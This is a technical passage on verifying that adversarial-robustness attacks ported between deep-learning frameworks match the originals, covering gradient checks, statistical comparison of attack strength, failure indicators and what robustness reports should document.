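A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values. If 1% of the gradient signs differ between the original and the port, PGD moves about 31 of those values in opposite directions on the two models. With a step size of 2/255, each of those 31 values differs by 4/255 between the two models after one step.

Whether this matters depends on the size of the gradient at those values. To a first approximation, a sign step of size α raises the loss by $\alpha\sum_i|g_i|$, where $g$ is the correct gradient. If the port has the wrong sign on a set $F$ of values, it loses the share

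$$\frac{2\sum_{i\in F}|g_i|}{\sum_i|g_i|}$$

of that increase. Suppose the 31 entries are a thousandth of the average size. The port then loses about 0.002% of the increase, which is harmless. If they are of average size it loses 2%, and if they are 20 times the average it loses 40%.

Rounding flips the sign of a gradient entry only where the entry is close to zero compared with the tolerance, and nearly all such disagreements should disappear in 64-bit. A fault is more likely if large entries disagree, if the disagreements remain in 64-bit, or if the same positions disagree across many images. In an image 32 pixels high, 31 disagreements could all lie along one edge in a single colour channel, which would suggest a padding fault.

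Exact zeros should be counted separately. A zero in one gradient and a tiny positive number in the other count as a disagreement, but the frameworks may differ only in the gradient they assign to ReLU at zero. If the port's gradient is zero over most of the image and the original's is not, the conversion has probably masked the gradient.

### Using finite differences to find the right gradient

When the two models agree on the loss but not on its gradient, the loss itself can show which gradient is right. The evaluator moves the image a small distance $h$ forwards and backwards along a direction $u$ of length 1 and calculates

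$$D_h(u)=\frac{L(x+hu)-L(x-hu)}{2h}$$

which should be close to $g\cdot u$ for the correct gradient $g$. This central difference is the estimate that some black-box attacks use, here taken along any direction. PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026) describes a checker that by default applies it to one input value at a time. PyTorch's fast mode checks a random direction instead, as does JAX's `check_grads`.

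To decide between two particular gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$, the best direction is the one in which they differ most:

$$u=\frac{g_A-g_B}{\lVert g_A-g_B\rVert_2}$$

Suppose the slope along $u$ is 0.31 according to the first gradient and 0.27 according to the second. If the central difference, which requires only two evaluations of the loss, is 0.3100, the first gradient is right. Along a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, the two slopes would typically differ by only 0.04/√3072, or about 0.0007.

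Finite differences need 64-bit precision. If the loss is about 2 and $h$ = 10⁻⁶, rounding the loss to 32-bit can cause an error of up to 0.12 in the estimated slope, compared with about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in 64-bit. The documentation of an older PyTorch release describes the gradient checker's default settings, including $h$ = 10⁻⁶, as suited to double precision. Making $h$ ever smaller doesn't help. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows that tiny input changes can make a network's output fluctuate through rounding alone, even when no ReLU switches on or off.

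Kinks are the other limit. Suppose a ReLU's input is −0.00004, where its slope is 0. With $h$ = 0.0001 the central difference straddles the kink at zero and gives

$$\frac{0.00006-0}{0.0002}=0.3$$

With $h$ = 0.00001, the central difference gives the correct answer, 0, so it is sensible to try several values of $h$ and trust the result only if they agree. This doesn't work exactly at the kink, where the central difference is ½ for every $h$ but the built-in ReLU has a gradient of 0. Calculating the slope separately on each side reveals the problem, because the two slopes are 0 and 1. The older framework Chainer had an option to detect such points by evaluating the function at five positions instead of two. The evaluator can also add a little noise to the image to move it off the kink, then repeat the test.

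Running the check on each model with its own loss can have three outcomes:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only one model's gradient matches its finite difference | The other model's backward pass is wrong or deliberately approximate. |
| Both match | The models compute different functions near this image. |
| Neither matches | There is a kink, $h$ is unsuitable, or a model changes between calls. |

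The copy that rounds its pixels produces the second outcome, because at an ordinary image its gradient and its finite difference for a small $h$ are both zero. It therefore passes the gradient check, and only comparing outputs on noisy images reveals the rounding.

### Why long attack paths diverge

Two correct implementations can produce quite different adversarial images. Once rounding flips the signs of a few gradient entries, the two programs compute the next gradients at slightly different images, so more signs differ. With ε = 8/255, the final images can differ by up to 16/255 in any pixel while both stay within ε of the original image.

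Differences can build up from one step of an attack to the next, so comparing the final images of a 100-step attack pixel by pixel is a poor test of whether the port is correct. A better test is to save every intermediate image from the attack on the original model, give each one to the port, and compare the two models' gradients at that image. This prevents the buildup and still detects faults that appear only far from the clean image.

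Two programs can report the same robust accuracy even if their attacks follow different paths. Reddy and colleagues compared their evaluation program, which used Foolbox's PGD, with code from Mądry's laboratory on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. With five steps, robust accuracy was the same at each of six budgets. With 20 steps, their program gave 45.73% and the laboratory's gave 45.72%, a difference of one image. Their own experiments all ran in TensorFlow, so this comparison doesn't test whether results agree across frameworks.

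A few disagreements are unavoidable because some adversarial images lie so close to the decision boundary that rounding can change their label. Le and Cao mention that even programs that prove robustness mathematically gave different results for the same check on different hardware in a 2025 competition. If an adversarial image fools only one of the two models, the evaluator can compare the gap between the image's top two logits with the tolerance. Rounding can explain the disagreement if the gap is smaller than the tolerance, but a much larger gap probably means that the port still has a fault.

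## How do you check that a ported attack is as strong as the original?

Once a ported model has passed these tests, any remaining gap between the two attacks' scores should come from the attack code, its settings or chance. To find out which, the evaluator runs the reference implementation on the original model in one framework and the port on the ported model in the other. The first comparison should be small enough to check by hand.

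### From one step to a short run

The attack's update rule can be tested without a model. The evaluator saves an original image, a current image and a gradient as arrays, passes them to the update code in both programs, and compares the next image. A few well-chosen pixels cover most of the likely mistakes. With ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale, a correct untargeted ℓ∞ PGD step gives these results:

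| Original pixel | Current pixel | Gradient | Correct next pixel | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 103 | 10⁻⁹ | 105 | no sign function (stays at about 103) |
| 100 | 107 | 1 | 108 | distance measured from the previous image (gives 109) |
| 100 | 107 | −1 | 105 | projection that pushes every change to the edge (gives 108) |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | no limit to valid pixel values (gives −1) |
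| 100 | 103 | 0 | 103 | sign function that never returns zero (gives 101 or 105) |

The next test puts the model back and runs one complete attack step on about 20 images. Both programs load the same preprocessed images, labels and starting noise, and the evaluator compares the loss, the gradient and the updated image. If the model and the update rule have each passed their tests, a difference probably comes from the code that connects them, which might, for example, use the wrong label or standardise the pixels twice.

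The next check runs both programs for about ten steps in 64-bit precision and saves every intermediate image. Two correct programs should agree on nearly every pixel. If they don't, the step at which they first differ is a clue to the cause. For an attack that starts from the original image with ε = 8 and α = 2, the projection cannot change the image during the first four steps, so a disagreement that begins at step 5 suggests a projection fault.

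The run also has to execute all of the attack's code. APGD checks whether to halve its step size at checkpoints that depend on the total number of steps, so a run set to ten steps reaches a checkpoint, while the first ten steps of a 100-step run do not.

Stopping rules, restarts and the choice of returned image need small, separate tests. The one-pixel example from the discussion of returned images works well as a toy model for testing that choice, because an attack succeeds on it if it returns its best iterate but not if it returns its last. To test restarts, the evaluator can save two starting points, one that leads to a success and one that doesn't, and run them in both orders. To test the stopping rule, the evaluator can put one easy image in a batch of hard ones and check that the results for the others don't change.

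### Full runs on models with known scores

A full run is most informative on a model whose score under the same attack is already public. Mądry and colleagues provided such a model in their *MNIST challenge* (2017), for which they trained a robust digit classifier in TensorFlow and invited other researchers to attack it. They released its weights in October 2017 and then kept a leaderboard of white-box attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. These are the robust accuracies:

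| Attack | Cross-entropy loss | Carlini–Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.36% | 96.40% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 92.52% | 93.04% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 random restarts | 89.62% | 89.71% |

The best attack submitted, in 2021, left the model with 88.00% accuracy. Restarts matter more for this model than for most, since 50 of them fool it on 290 more of the 10,000 images than a single run with cross-entropy.

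The leaderboard accuracies are far enough apart to help diagnose a faulty port. If a port of 100-step PGD leaves accuracy at about 96.4%, it is no stronger than FGSM, and the steps after the first probably have no effect. If a port with 50 restarts leaves accuracy at about 92.5%, it may be reusing the same starting point or keeping the result of only one run. The leaderboard doesn't list step sizes, so a difference of a few tenths of a point could come from the settings.

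Testing a ported attack on one model is not enough. Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may have become overfitted to the few models everyone tests them on. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the best attack beat the second by only 0.03 percentage points, and the second beat the third by 0.04. RobustBench offers more than 80 other models, most of them with published AutoAttack scores.

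One check is to run the ported attack on a model that it should certainly break. Carlini and colleagues recommend this for any new attack, using models known or built to be insecure, because it is easy to write an attack that never works. But testing on an undefended network at the usual perturbation budget reveals only large faults, since even a fairly weak port may reduce the network's accuracy to 0%. A smaller budget, at which the original attack succeeds on about half the images, distinguishes a good port from a mediocre one much better.

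Full runs can be slow, which is another reason to do the short tests first. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on four models using one data-centre GPU, each model took between 1.6 and 15.1 hours.

### Exchanging the altered images

The original and ported attacks should both save their altered images, and a separate script should score both sets, because an attack's own success count may come from a model in the wrong mode or include images that the attack found but didn't return.

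Mądry and colleagues used this arrangement for their challenges. Entrants could write an attack in any framework as long as they sent in an array of images. *run_attack.py*, the scoring script for CIFAR-10, loads the array and applies three checks before it runs the original TensorFlow model:

- The array has 10,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, with the colour channels last.
- Every value lies between 0 and 255, give or take 0.0001.
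- No value differs from the original image by more than ε plus 0.0001.

These checks catch many porting mistakes. An array in PyTorch's channel order fails the shape check. If somebody reshapes it instead of transposing it, it passes the shape check, but the scrambled pixels exceed the budget. Images on a 0–1 scale pass the range check, since their values lie within 0 to 255, but they also exceed the budget.

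A scoring script should also check that all values are finite, because its range and budget checks miss NaN, the value that computers use for an undefined result. A port can produce NaN pixels by dividing by zero, for instance when it normalises a zero gradient for an ℓ2 step. Every "greater than" or "less than" comparison with NaN is false, so the script won't flag these pixels as out of range or over budget. The model then computes meaningless logits, and the script will probably count the image as a success.

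After scoring, the evaluator tests each valid image on both copies of the model:

| Result for one image | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The original attack's version fools both copies, and the port found nothing | The port's search is weaker here, or was unlucky. |
| The port's version fools both copies, and the original attack found nothing | The port's search is stronger here, or was lucky. |
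| A version fools only the copy it was made on | The copies differ near the decision boundary. |
| The attack reported a success, but the saved version fools neither copy | The attack returned the wrong image, the file lost precision, or the model was in training mode during the attack. |

A single image of the first kind means little. If there are many, the evaluator can follow the original attack's path on each one and check whether the port computes the same step at every point.

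### The worst case over both programs

Suppose an evaluator runs both attacks on 10,000 test images and counts every image the model misclassifies afterwards as broken, including those it misclassified before the attack.

| | Port breaks it | Port fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Original attack breaks it** | 4,970 | 30 |
| **Original attack fails** | 10 | 4,990 |

The original attack leaves a robust accuracy of 50.00% and the port leaves 50.20%. But only 4,990 images survive both attacks, so robust accuracy is at most 49.90%. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to report this combined figure. If $c_a(i)$ is 1 when the model still classifies image $i$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise, then

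$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a}\,c_a(i)\;\le\;\min_{a}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_a(i)$$

The left side uses the strongest attack for each image, while the right side uses the single attack that is strongest on average. The two sides are equal only if one attack succeeds on every image that any of the attacks succeeds on.

Adversarial images found by the ported attack have to be checked on the original model, because the score describes that model. If only 8 of the port's 10 extra images also fool the original, the upper bound on its robust accuracy is 49.92%. RobustBench similarly lists, next to each AutoAttack score, the worst case over AutoAttack and all other known evaluations. For one model, this lowers the figure from 64.64% to 64.58%.

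The combined score is the best estimate of the model's robustness, but you can't use it to tell whether the port is as strong as the original. A useless port would leave the combined score at 50.00%, the original attack's score. Comparing one model's combined score with another model's score under a single attack is also unfair.

A model that behaves randomly may misclassify an altered image once and classify it correctly the next time, so repeated attempts add accidental successes to the total. The evaluator should fix the number of repetitions in advance and count an image as broken only if the model errs in, say, most of them.

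### How Gowal and colleagues checked their evaluation

Gowal and colleagues compared their evaluation with published scores before relying on it. They ran it on two public CIFAR-10 models and compared the robust accuracies with those on the AutoAttack leaderboard:

| Model | Their evaluation | AutoAttack leaderboard | Difference in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues (2020) | 53.38% | 53.42% | 4 |
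| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 59.47% | 59.53% | 6 |

Gowal and colleagues' evaluation was slightly stronger than AutoAttack on both models, but it was not a port of AutoAttack. They ran APGD with cross-entropy and then with the DLR loss, each for 100 steps from five starting points, followed by MultiTargeted, an attack from their own laboratory, for 200 steps from ten starting points. They left out FAB and the black-box Square Attack, which AutoAttack includes. The agreement between the two evaluations is good evidence that theirs was strong enough for these models, but it doesn't show that any component matched its counterpart line by line. Where they give these figures, they don't mention which framework ran the two models, so the check can't isolate a framework effect.

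The differences of four and six images are net totals. The two evaluations may have broken almost the same images, or each may have broken about a hundred that the other missed. Only per-image results could show which happened.

Passing such a check on one dataset may not mean the attack is as strong on another. On the two CIFAR-100 networks mentioned earlier, AutoAttack broke 64 and 82 more images than their evaluation did. An evaluator who validated the program on CIFAR-10 and then used it on CIFAR-100 would have overestimated robustness by up to 0.8 points. It is safer to repeat the check on at least one public model for each dataset.

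### Telling a real gap from chance

A robust accuracy of 50% on 10,000 images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{10{,}000}}=0.5\ \text{percentage points}$$

The 0.2-point gap between 50.00% and 50.20% is small relative to this standard error, but that doesn't show the gap is negligible, because the standard error is for separate samples of images and both attacks ran on the same ones.

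McNemar's test uses only the images on which the two programs disagree. In the example, 30 images are broken only by the original attack and 10 only by the port. If the programs were equally strong, each of these 40 images would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like 40 tosses of a coin. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(30-10)^2}{30+10}=10$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven in only about one of 500 experiments, so the port is almost certainly weaker. When there are fewer than about 25 disagreements, an exact calculation with coin tosses is more reliable than the formula.

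The net figures from Gowal and colleagues can't settle whether one evaluation was really stronger, because the same test's p-value also depends on the total number of disagreements. On the second model, a net difference of six would give a p-value of 0.03 if the disagreements split six to none, but about 0.7 if they split 106 to 100.

Random starts also cause disagreement, and the evaluator can measure how much by running the original attack twice with different seeds. Suppose the two runs disagree on 38 images, 20 one way and 18 the other. Then 40 disagreements between the original and the port would be normal, but a 30-to-10 split would still be suspicious.

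Croce and colleagues measured how much AutoAttack's score depends on the seed. Besides the ImageNet model mentioned earlier, they evaluated three CIFAR models with four seeds each:

| Model's dataset and norm | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 62.82% | 0.016 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 78.80% | 0.000 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 28.84% | 0.018 points |

A standard deviation of 0.016 points is less than two images in 10,000, so a port of AutoAttack that differed from the original by 0.2 points would be far outside the usual variation. But four seeds give only a rough estimate, and AutoAttack's results vary less than those of its component attacks because it is an ensemble. A single PGD run may vary much more, as the large effect of restarts on the MNIST model suggests.

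### Choosing an equivalence margin

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove that two attacks are equally strong. If, out of 100 images, the original breaks one that the port doesn't and the port breaks one that the original doesn't, the measured gap is zero and the p-value is 1, but the test could easily have missed a real gap of two percentage points.

To show equivalence, the evaluator decides in advance what gap would be too small to matter, and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. If $b$ images are broken only by the original attack and $c$ only by the port, the gap and its standard error are

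$$d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{SE}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

as long as the gap is small. With 30 and 10 disagreements in 10,000 images, $d$ is 0.20 points and the standard error is 0.063 points. The usual 90% interval, $d\pm1.645\,\text{SE}$, runs from 0.10 to 0.30 points. The port is significantly weaker than the original, yet it is equivalent for any purpose that tolerates a margin of half a point. It would fail with a margin of 0.2 points.

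The margin should be well below the differences the evaluator wants to interpret. A margin of half a point may be acceptable if a new defence claims an improvement of five points, but it is too large for ranking attacks that differ by 0.03 points. There seems to be no agreed standard. With a margin of 0.1 points on 10,000 images, even a port with no net gap passes only if it disagrees with the original on at most about 36 images.

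Often the evaluator only needs to check that the port isn't weaker than the original, because a port that breaks more images is acceptable as long as all its adversarial images are valid. It is then enough to show that the upper end of the interval, here 0.30 points, lies below the margin.

### Sanity tests that need no reference

When no reference implementation still runs, an evaluator can test the ported attack by itself. Carlini and colleagues list tests that apply to any attack and check relationships that should hold if its search is working.

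| Test | Expected result | What a failure suggests in a port |
|---|---|---|
| Compare many steps with one step | Many steps break at least as many images. | wrong step direction, or successes lost on the way |
| Double the number of steps | The score hardly changes. | too few steps, or steps that are too short |
| Raise the budget | The success rate never falls. | step size or projection not tied to ε |
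| Remove the budget | The attack breaks every image. | vanishing gradients or an unsuitable loss |
| Try a black-box attack | It breaks fewer images than the gradient attack. | masked gradients |
| Try random noise within the budget | It finds almost nothing that the gradient attack missed. | a search that hardly moves |

Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps for perturbation budgets around 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries, so a short black-box run that finds few adversarial examples is weak evidence that the gradient attack works. For random-noise attacks, they suggest trying a few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred images.

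The budget test should run the attack separately at each budget. An adversarial example found at ε = 4/255 is also valid at 8/255, so a program that carries successes over from smaller budgets can never show the success rate falling as the budget grows, even if its search at the larger budget is broken.

A correct port can still fail the black-box test if the original white-box attack is weaker than the black-box one. On the MNIST challenge model, 100-step PGD with 50 restarts leaves 89.62% robust accuracy, while the black-box Square Attack leaves 88.25%. Square Attack breaks 137 more images, so even a perfect port of that PGD attack would fail. The failure is still a useful warning, because stronger white-box attacks later brought robust accuracy below 88.25%. AutoAttack automatically gives a similar warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient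 attacks have finished.

Carlini and colleagues say that a completely ineffective defence may pass every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest defences fail some items.

### Sabre: more steps, higher accuracy

The defence Sabre, whose later versions caused the dispute described earlier, shows how much these simple tests can reveal. Sabre filters an input before passing it to an ordinary classifier. A leading security conference accepted the paper for 2024, although its printed results already broke two of the rules. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini points out that 100 steps of PGD left a higher accuracy than the single step of FGSM. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy even rose with the number of steps:

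| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 83.57% |
| FGSM, 1 step | 91.21% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 95.40% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 95.68% |

The paper also showed an accuracy of about 92.66% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. True robust accuracy can't be that high, because that budget is enough to turn every image into the same grey square. GPT-4 found both problems when Carlini gave it the checklist and screenshots of the results.

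Sabre's developers replied that iterative attacks would be stronger only if they stopped changing an image once the model misclassified it, which common implementations don't do. They have a point, because an attack can step back out of a region where the model errs. They also argued that an adversarial example may exist at a budget of 0.5 without any attack finding it. That is true, but in saying so they concede that the figure measured the attack's failure. At that budget, an evaluator can make an adversarial example without a search by turning the image into a grey square.

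The cause was one line of code in the evaluation that treated the slope of Sabre's filter as 1. This trick is meant for operations without a useful gradient, but the filter already had a useful gradient. When Carlini removed the line, seven-step PGD reduced accuracy on MNIST to less than 5%, and 100 steps reduced it to 0%. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at 8/255 was also 0%.

The developers then added rounding to the defence, which introduced a different fault. The graph of ideal rounding is a staircase with flat steps, but each step in theirs sloped slightly downwards, so the gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. This function would have passed a finite-difference check with a small $h$, because the gradient was correct for the tiny slope between jumps. Comparing PGD with a single-step attack or with random noise is a better way to catch such a fault, because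 it measures what the search achieves.

All of this happened within PyTorch, but a port can easily acquire the same faults, for instance if someone copies a gradient approximation from a framework where it was necessary to one where it isn't.

Carlini also offered to prove that the last attack worked by sending the developers saved adversarial examples. The developers would only have needed to run the defence on the files, but according to Carlini, they were unwilling to do so despite several requests.

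### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues devised automatic measurements for several common attack failures. Each is meant to detect one kind of failure, which makes them useful for locating a fault in a port.

| Indicator | It triggers when | Possible cause in a port |
|---|---|---|
| I1, Unavailable Gradients | the gradient is zero or its computation fails | clipped probabilities or a rounding layer |
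| I2, Unstable Predictions | the loss changes by an average of at least 10% at 100 random points very close to the image | dropout left on |
| I3, Silent Success | the path contains an adversarial example, but the returned image isn't one | last iterate returned |
| I4, Incomplete Optimization | the last 10 steps bring at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | too few steps, or steps that are too short |
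| I5, Transfer Failure | the image fools the model used for the attack but not the target | a converted copy that differs from the original |
| I6, Unconstrained Attack Failure | the attack fails even without a budget | vanishing gradients or an unsuitable loss |

The evaluator first checks I1 and I2 on about ten images, because a full run is pointless if the gradients are unusable. Next, the evaluator runs the attack, checks I3 to I5, and fixes any problems they reveal. If the attack still fails on many images, the evaluator checks I6 last.

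The thresholds seem reasonable. For I2, the loss changed by at most about 3% on seven of the nine models that Pintor and colleagues tested, and by at least 40% on the two with noisy gradients. Any threshold between 10% and 30% would have separated the two groups. Standard PGD triggered none of the indicators on either an undefended network or an adversarially trained one.

When PGD lacked the sign function in the evaluation of the adversarial-input detector described earlier, I4 triggered on 74% of the images and I6 on 8 of the 10 tested. For the defence that PGD had attacked for only ten steps, I4 triggered on every image. But I4 misses an attack that makes no progress. On the distilled digit classifier, the loss stayed constant, so the last ten steps brought no improvement and the attack appeared to have converged, but I1 and I6 detected the failure.

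I5 is especially useful after a conversion. If the attack runs on a converted copy and the evaluator treats the original as the target, I5 counts the images that fool the copy but not the original. Pintor and colleagues tested it on a defence that compresses images as JPEG files. Its evaluators had attacked the network without the compression and then transferred the images to the full defence. I5 triggered on 78% of these images, and an attack that accounted for the compression reduced robust accuracy from 74% to about 1%.

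I6 is harder to interpret. It triggered for all six published robust models on which Pintor and colleagues ran APGD, in most cases on two to five of the ten images tested. Their conclusion that these models' evaluations are unreliable may be too strong, because getting stuck far from the original image doesn't prove that the attack misses adversarial examples within 8/255. Comparing the indicators for both programs is a more informative way to check a port. If I6 triggers on the same four images in both, the behaviour probably comes from the original. If I4 triggers on 3% of images for the original and 60% for the port, the port's loop is worth checking.

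### Faithful ports of weak attacks

Comparing a port with a reference implementation can't show that the attack is strong, because a faithful port of a weak attack also passes. Gowal and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network with MART, a variant of adversarial training, and measured a robust accuracy of 71.08% with 20-step PGD. Their stronger set of attacks reduced it to 60.63%. A perfect port of 20-step PGD would reproduce the 71.08%, with matching gradients and paths and a p-value of 1, but would miss the same thousand or more adversarial examples as the original.

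The same is true of a flaw that both programs share, such as returning the last iterate. The single-program tests catch some of these cases, but Pintor and colleagues warn that even when no indicator triggers, a more powerful attack may still succeed. Even a correct implementation of FGSM in DeepSec would have been too weak to measure robustness.

Even when a ported attack passes its parity tests, the evaluation still needs a second, stronger attack that works differently. PGD and BIM differ mainly in PGD's random start, so using both adds little. For a new kind of defence, Carlini and colleagues consider even a varied set of standard attacks insufficient and ask for an attack designed for that defence.

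## What should a robustness report state so that others can reproduce it?

Checks on a port help other people only if the evaluator reports them. Carlini and colleagues, RobustBench, NeurIPS and the EU's AI Act all have rules or advice on what to document, but none requires evidence that a port is faithful.

### What existing guidance requires

Carlini and colleagues give the most detailed advice. They want evaluators to state the threat model, the clean accuracy and all the settings of each attack, especially the number of iterations, and to explain how they chose those settings. If a defence can refuse to classify an input, the report should also show how clean accuracy changes as the defence refuses more inputs. Evaluators should combine results from several attacks image by image.

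A robustness report should come with the evaluated model, its code, an installation guide that lists all dependencies, and a one-line script that runs the full defence on an input. Developers usually write their code to run experiments quickly, but a newcomer first needs a simple, correct version.

RobustBench can enforce its rules by keeping a model off the leaderboard. It accepts only models that generally have non-zero gradients, have a deterministic forward pass and don't run an optimisation loop to classify an input. Croce and colleagues explain that even the definition of robust accuracy would have to change for random models. They rerun AutoAttack on submitted models. In their paper, they also allowed temporary entries without weights, marked "unverified". Under both routes in the current instructions, submitters share the weights, either for public download or privately by email.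 Anyone whose attack lowers a listed score can submit the result through a separate form.

RobustBench's software writes a record for each model. The example that Croce and colleagues print has twelve fields, including the architecture, ε, the robust accuracy that the original paper reported (58%) and the one that AutoAttack measured (53.42%). It has no field for the framework, library versions or seed. It also has no field for conversion, although someone with a JAX model would normally have to convert or wrap it first, because the example code for producing a record uses PyTorch. The library's automatic tests compare clean accuracy with the stored value, so a converted copy with masked gradients would pass them.

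The machine learning conference NeurIPS rejects papers submitted without its checklist. Authors must answer whether their instructions contain "the exact command and environment" needed to rerun the main experiments. NeurIPS (2022) already used this wording. Other questions cover hyperparameters, hardware, running time, the versions of existing code and models, and what kind of variation the error bars measure. But authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and NeurIPS lets them withhold code because it is proprietary. The checklist also asks about language models, but only those that are an important or unusual part of the core method, so an author could reasonably decide that the question doesn't cover a coding agent that translated an attack.

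An older checklist for machine learning papers, hosted by McGill University, adds all preprocessing steps and the evaluation code.

The EU's AI Act will create legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in employment or education. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must be appropriately robust and, where appropriate, include measures against adversarial examples. The article doesn't specify how to measure robustness, but the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in these provisions and hope their analysis will inform future standards and methods.

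A 2026 amendment set new dates for these duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. For the second group, the amendment published on EUR-Lex also lets the Commission limit some requirements where other product laws offer equivalent protection.

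The European Commission's *Annex 4* will require providers to document their testing procedures and robustness metrics and keep signed, dated test reports. It also requires "the versions of relevant software or firmware", according to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu. That may include the framework in the finished product, but it is less clear whether it includes a different framework used only for the test.

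| Guidance | Framework and version | Evidence that a port is faithful | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | through the list of dependencies | not required | nobody |
| RobustBench | not in the record | not required | anyone who wants a leaderboard entry |
| NeurIPS checklist | through the description of the environment | not required | authors must answer, but may answer "no" |
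| EU AI Act | "relevant software" | not required | providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 |

NIST's taxonomy and the ISO/IEC 24029 standards on the robustness of neural networks are voluntary unless a contract or law refers to them. The taxonomy gives evaluators standard terms for describing the threat model, but it is not a reporting format. Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 gives an overview of assessment methods. Part 2 covers formal methods, which prove robustness instead of searching for adversarial examples, so it offers little direct help with reporting a ported attack.

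### What a cross-framework report needs

Much of what a report needs is already in this guidance. The rest follows from known failures of ports.

| Field | Why a reader needs it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model, with the pixel scale of ε | A budget of 8/255 changes its meaning after standardisation. | guidance; pixel scale inferred |
| Clean accuracy, number of images and which ones | Scores on different images or with different denominators aren't comparable. | guidance |
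| Training framework and evaluation framework, with versions | Defaults differ between frameworks and between releases. | guidance for the environment; naming both inferred |
| Source and commit of the attack code, with any changes | Libraries implement the same attack differently. | guidance for the version; commit inferred |
| Conversion tool or script, with manual changes | Conversion can change outputs or mask gradients. | inferred |
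| Preprocessing | Resizing or channel order can change the input before the attack begins. | guidance |
| Hardware, numerical precision and batch size | All three can affect rounding. | guidance for hardware; the rest inferred |
| Loss, steps, step size, restarts and stopping rule | A change in any of them can weaken the attack. | guidance |
| Returned iterate | Returning the last image can discard successes. | inferred |
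| Seeds and variation between runs | A small gap may be due to chance. | guidance |
| Parity results, with tolerances and test inputs | They show how well the copy represents the original. | inferred |
| Saved adversarial examples | Other people can check successes without repeating the search. | inferred |

A commit identifies one exact state of a code repository. It matters because researchers often install code straight from a repository. The installation command Croce and colleagues recommend for RobustBench fetches the newest code, so two people who run it a month apart may get different versions. If a report gives only the library's name, or even its last release number, readers can't tell which version was used.

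The number of images is easy to leave out. In the same instructions, Croce and colleagues give three robust accuracies for one CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255. The leaderboard score from AutoAttack is 59.53%, Foolbox's PGD gives 58%, and a shortened AutoAttack with two of its four attacks gives 52%. The shortened AutoAttack should not be stronger than the full version, but the two lower figures come from only 50 images, so their standard error is about seven percentage points.

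Saved adversarial examples make the perturbation budget easy to check. At the end of a run, AutoAttack prints the largest change to any pixel, the number of undefined values, and the highest and lowest pixel values. In the shortened run, the largest change was 0.03137 (8/255), and there were no undefined values. A report can easily include this line, and anyone with the saved images can recompute it.

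### The same result reported in two ways

Suppose a team trains a CIFAR-10 classifier in JAX, converts it to PyTorch and runs AutoAttack on the copy. Everything about this team and its model is invented, including the numbers. A typical paper would report the result in one line:

> Our model achieves 56.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack (ℓ∞, ε = 8/255).

A full report of the same invented evaluation could look like this:

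| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Threat model | white-box; any wrong class counts; ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 on pixels from 0 to 1, before standardisation |
| Images | all 10,000 test images; clean accuracy 88.41% |
| Training framework | JAX 0.7.2 with Flax 0.12.0 |
| Evaluation framework | PyTorch 2.9.1 |
| Attack code | AutoAttack from its inventors' repository, commit 4b7e19c, no changes |
| Conversion | network rewritten by hand; released script copies the weights |
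| Preprocessing | pixels divided by 255; standardisation inside the model |
| Precision and hardware | 32-bit, TF32 off, one Nvidia A100, batches of 500 |
| Attack settings | standard version with all four attacks; returns the original image if it finds no adversarial example |
| Seed | 0; one run only |
| Output parity | same label on all 10,000 clean images; largest logit difference 0.00004, tolerance 0.0001, on 512 clean, 512 noisy and 512 adversarial images |
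| Gradient parity | on the same inputs, 99.97% of signs agree in 32-bit and all agree in 64-bit |
| AutoAttack on the PyTorch copy | breaks 3,211 of 8,841 correctly classified images; robust accuracy 56.30% |
| Same altered images on the JAX original | 3,209 of the 3,211 fool it; robust accuracy at most 56.32% |
| Second attack, run on the JAX original | PGD with cross-entropy, 100 steps of 2/255, five random starts, best iterate; breaks 4 further images |
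| Worst case for the JAX original | 5,628 images survive; robust accuracy at most 56.28% |
| Saved files | weights with a checksum, all altered images as 32-bit arrays, result for each image |

The original model and its converted copy both score 56.3% after rounding, but the one-line claim omits that its score belongs to the copy. The full report gives a separate score for the original and shows that two of the 3,211 adversarial examples failed to transfer. It also states that the team ran AutoAttack with only one seed. This is a minor weakness for a deterministic model like this one, because AutoAttack's score normally varies by only a few hundredths of a point between seeds.

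If the team had made a mistake, a reader's chances of finding it would depend on which version they had:

| Mistake | With the one-line claim | With the full report and its files |
|---|---|---|
| The team used a weak attack such as FGSM. | visible | visible |
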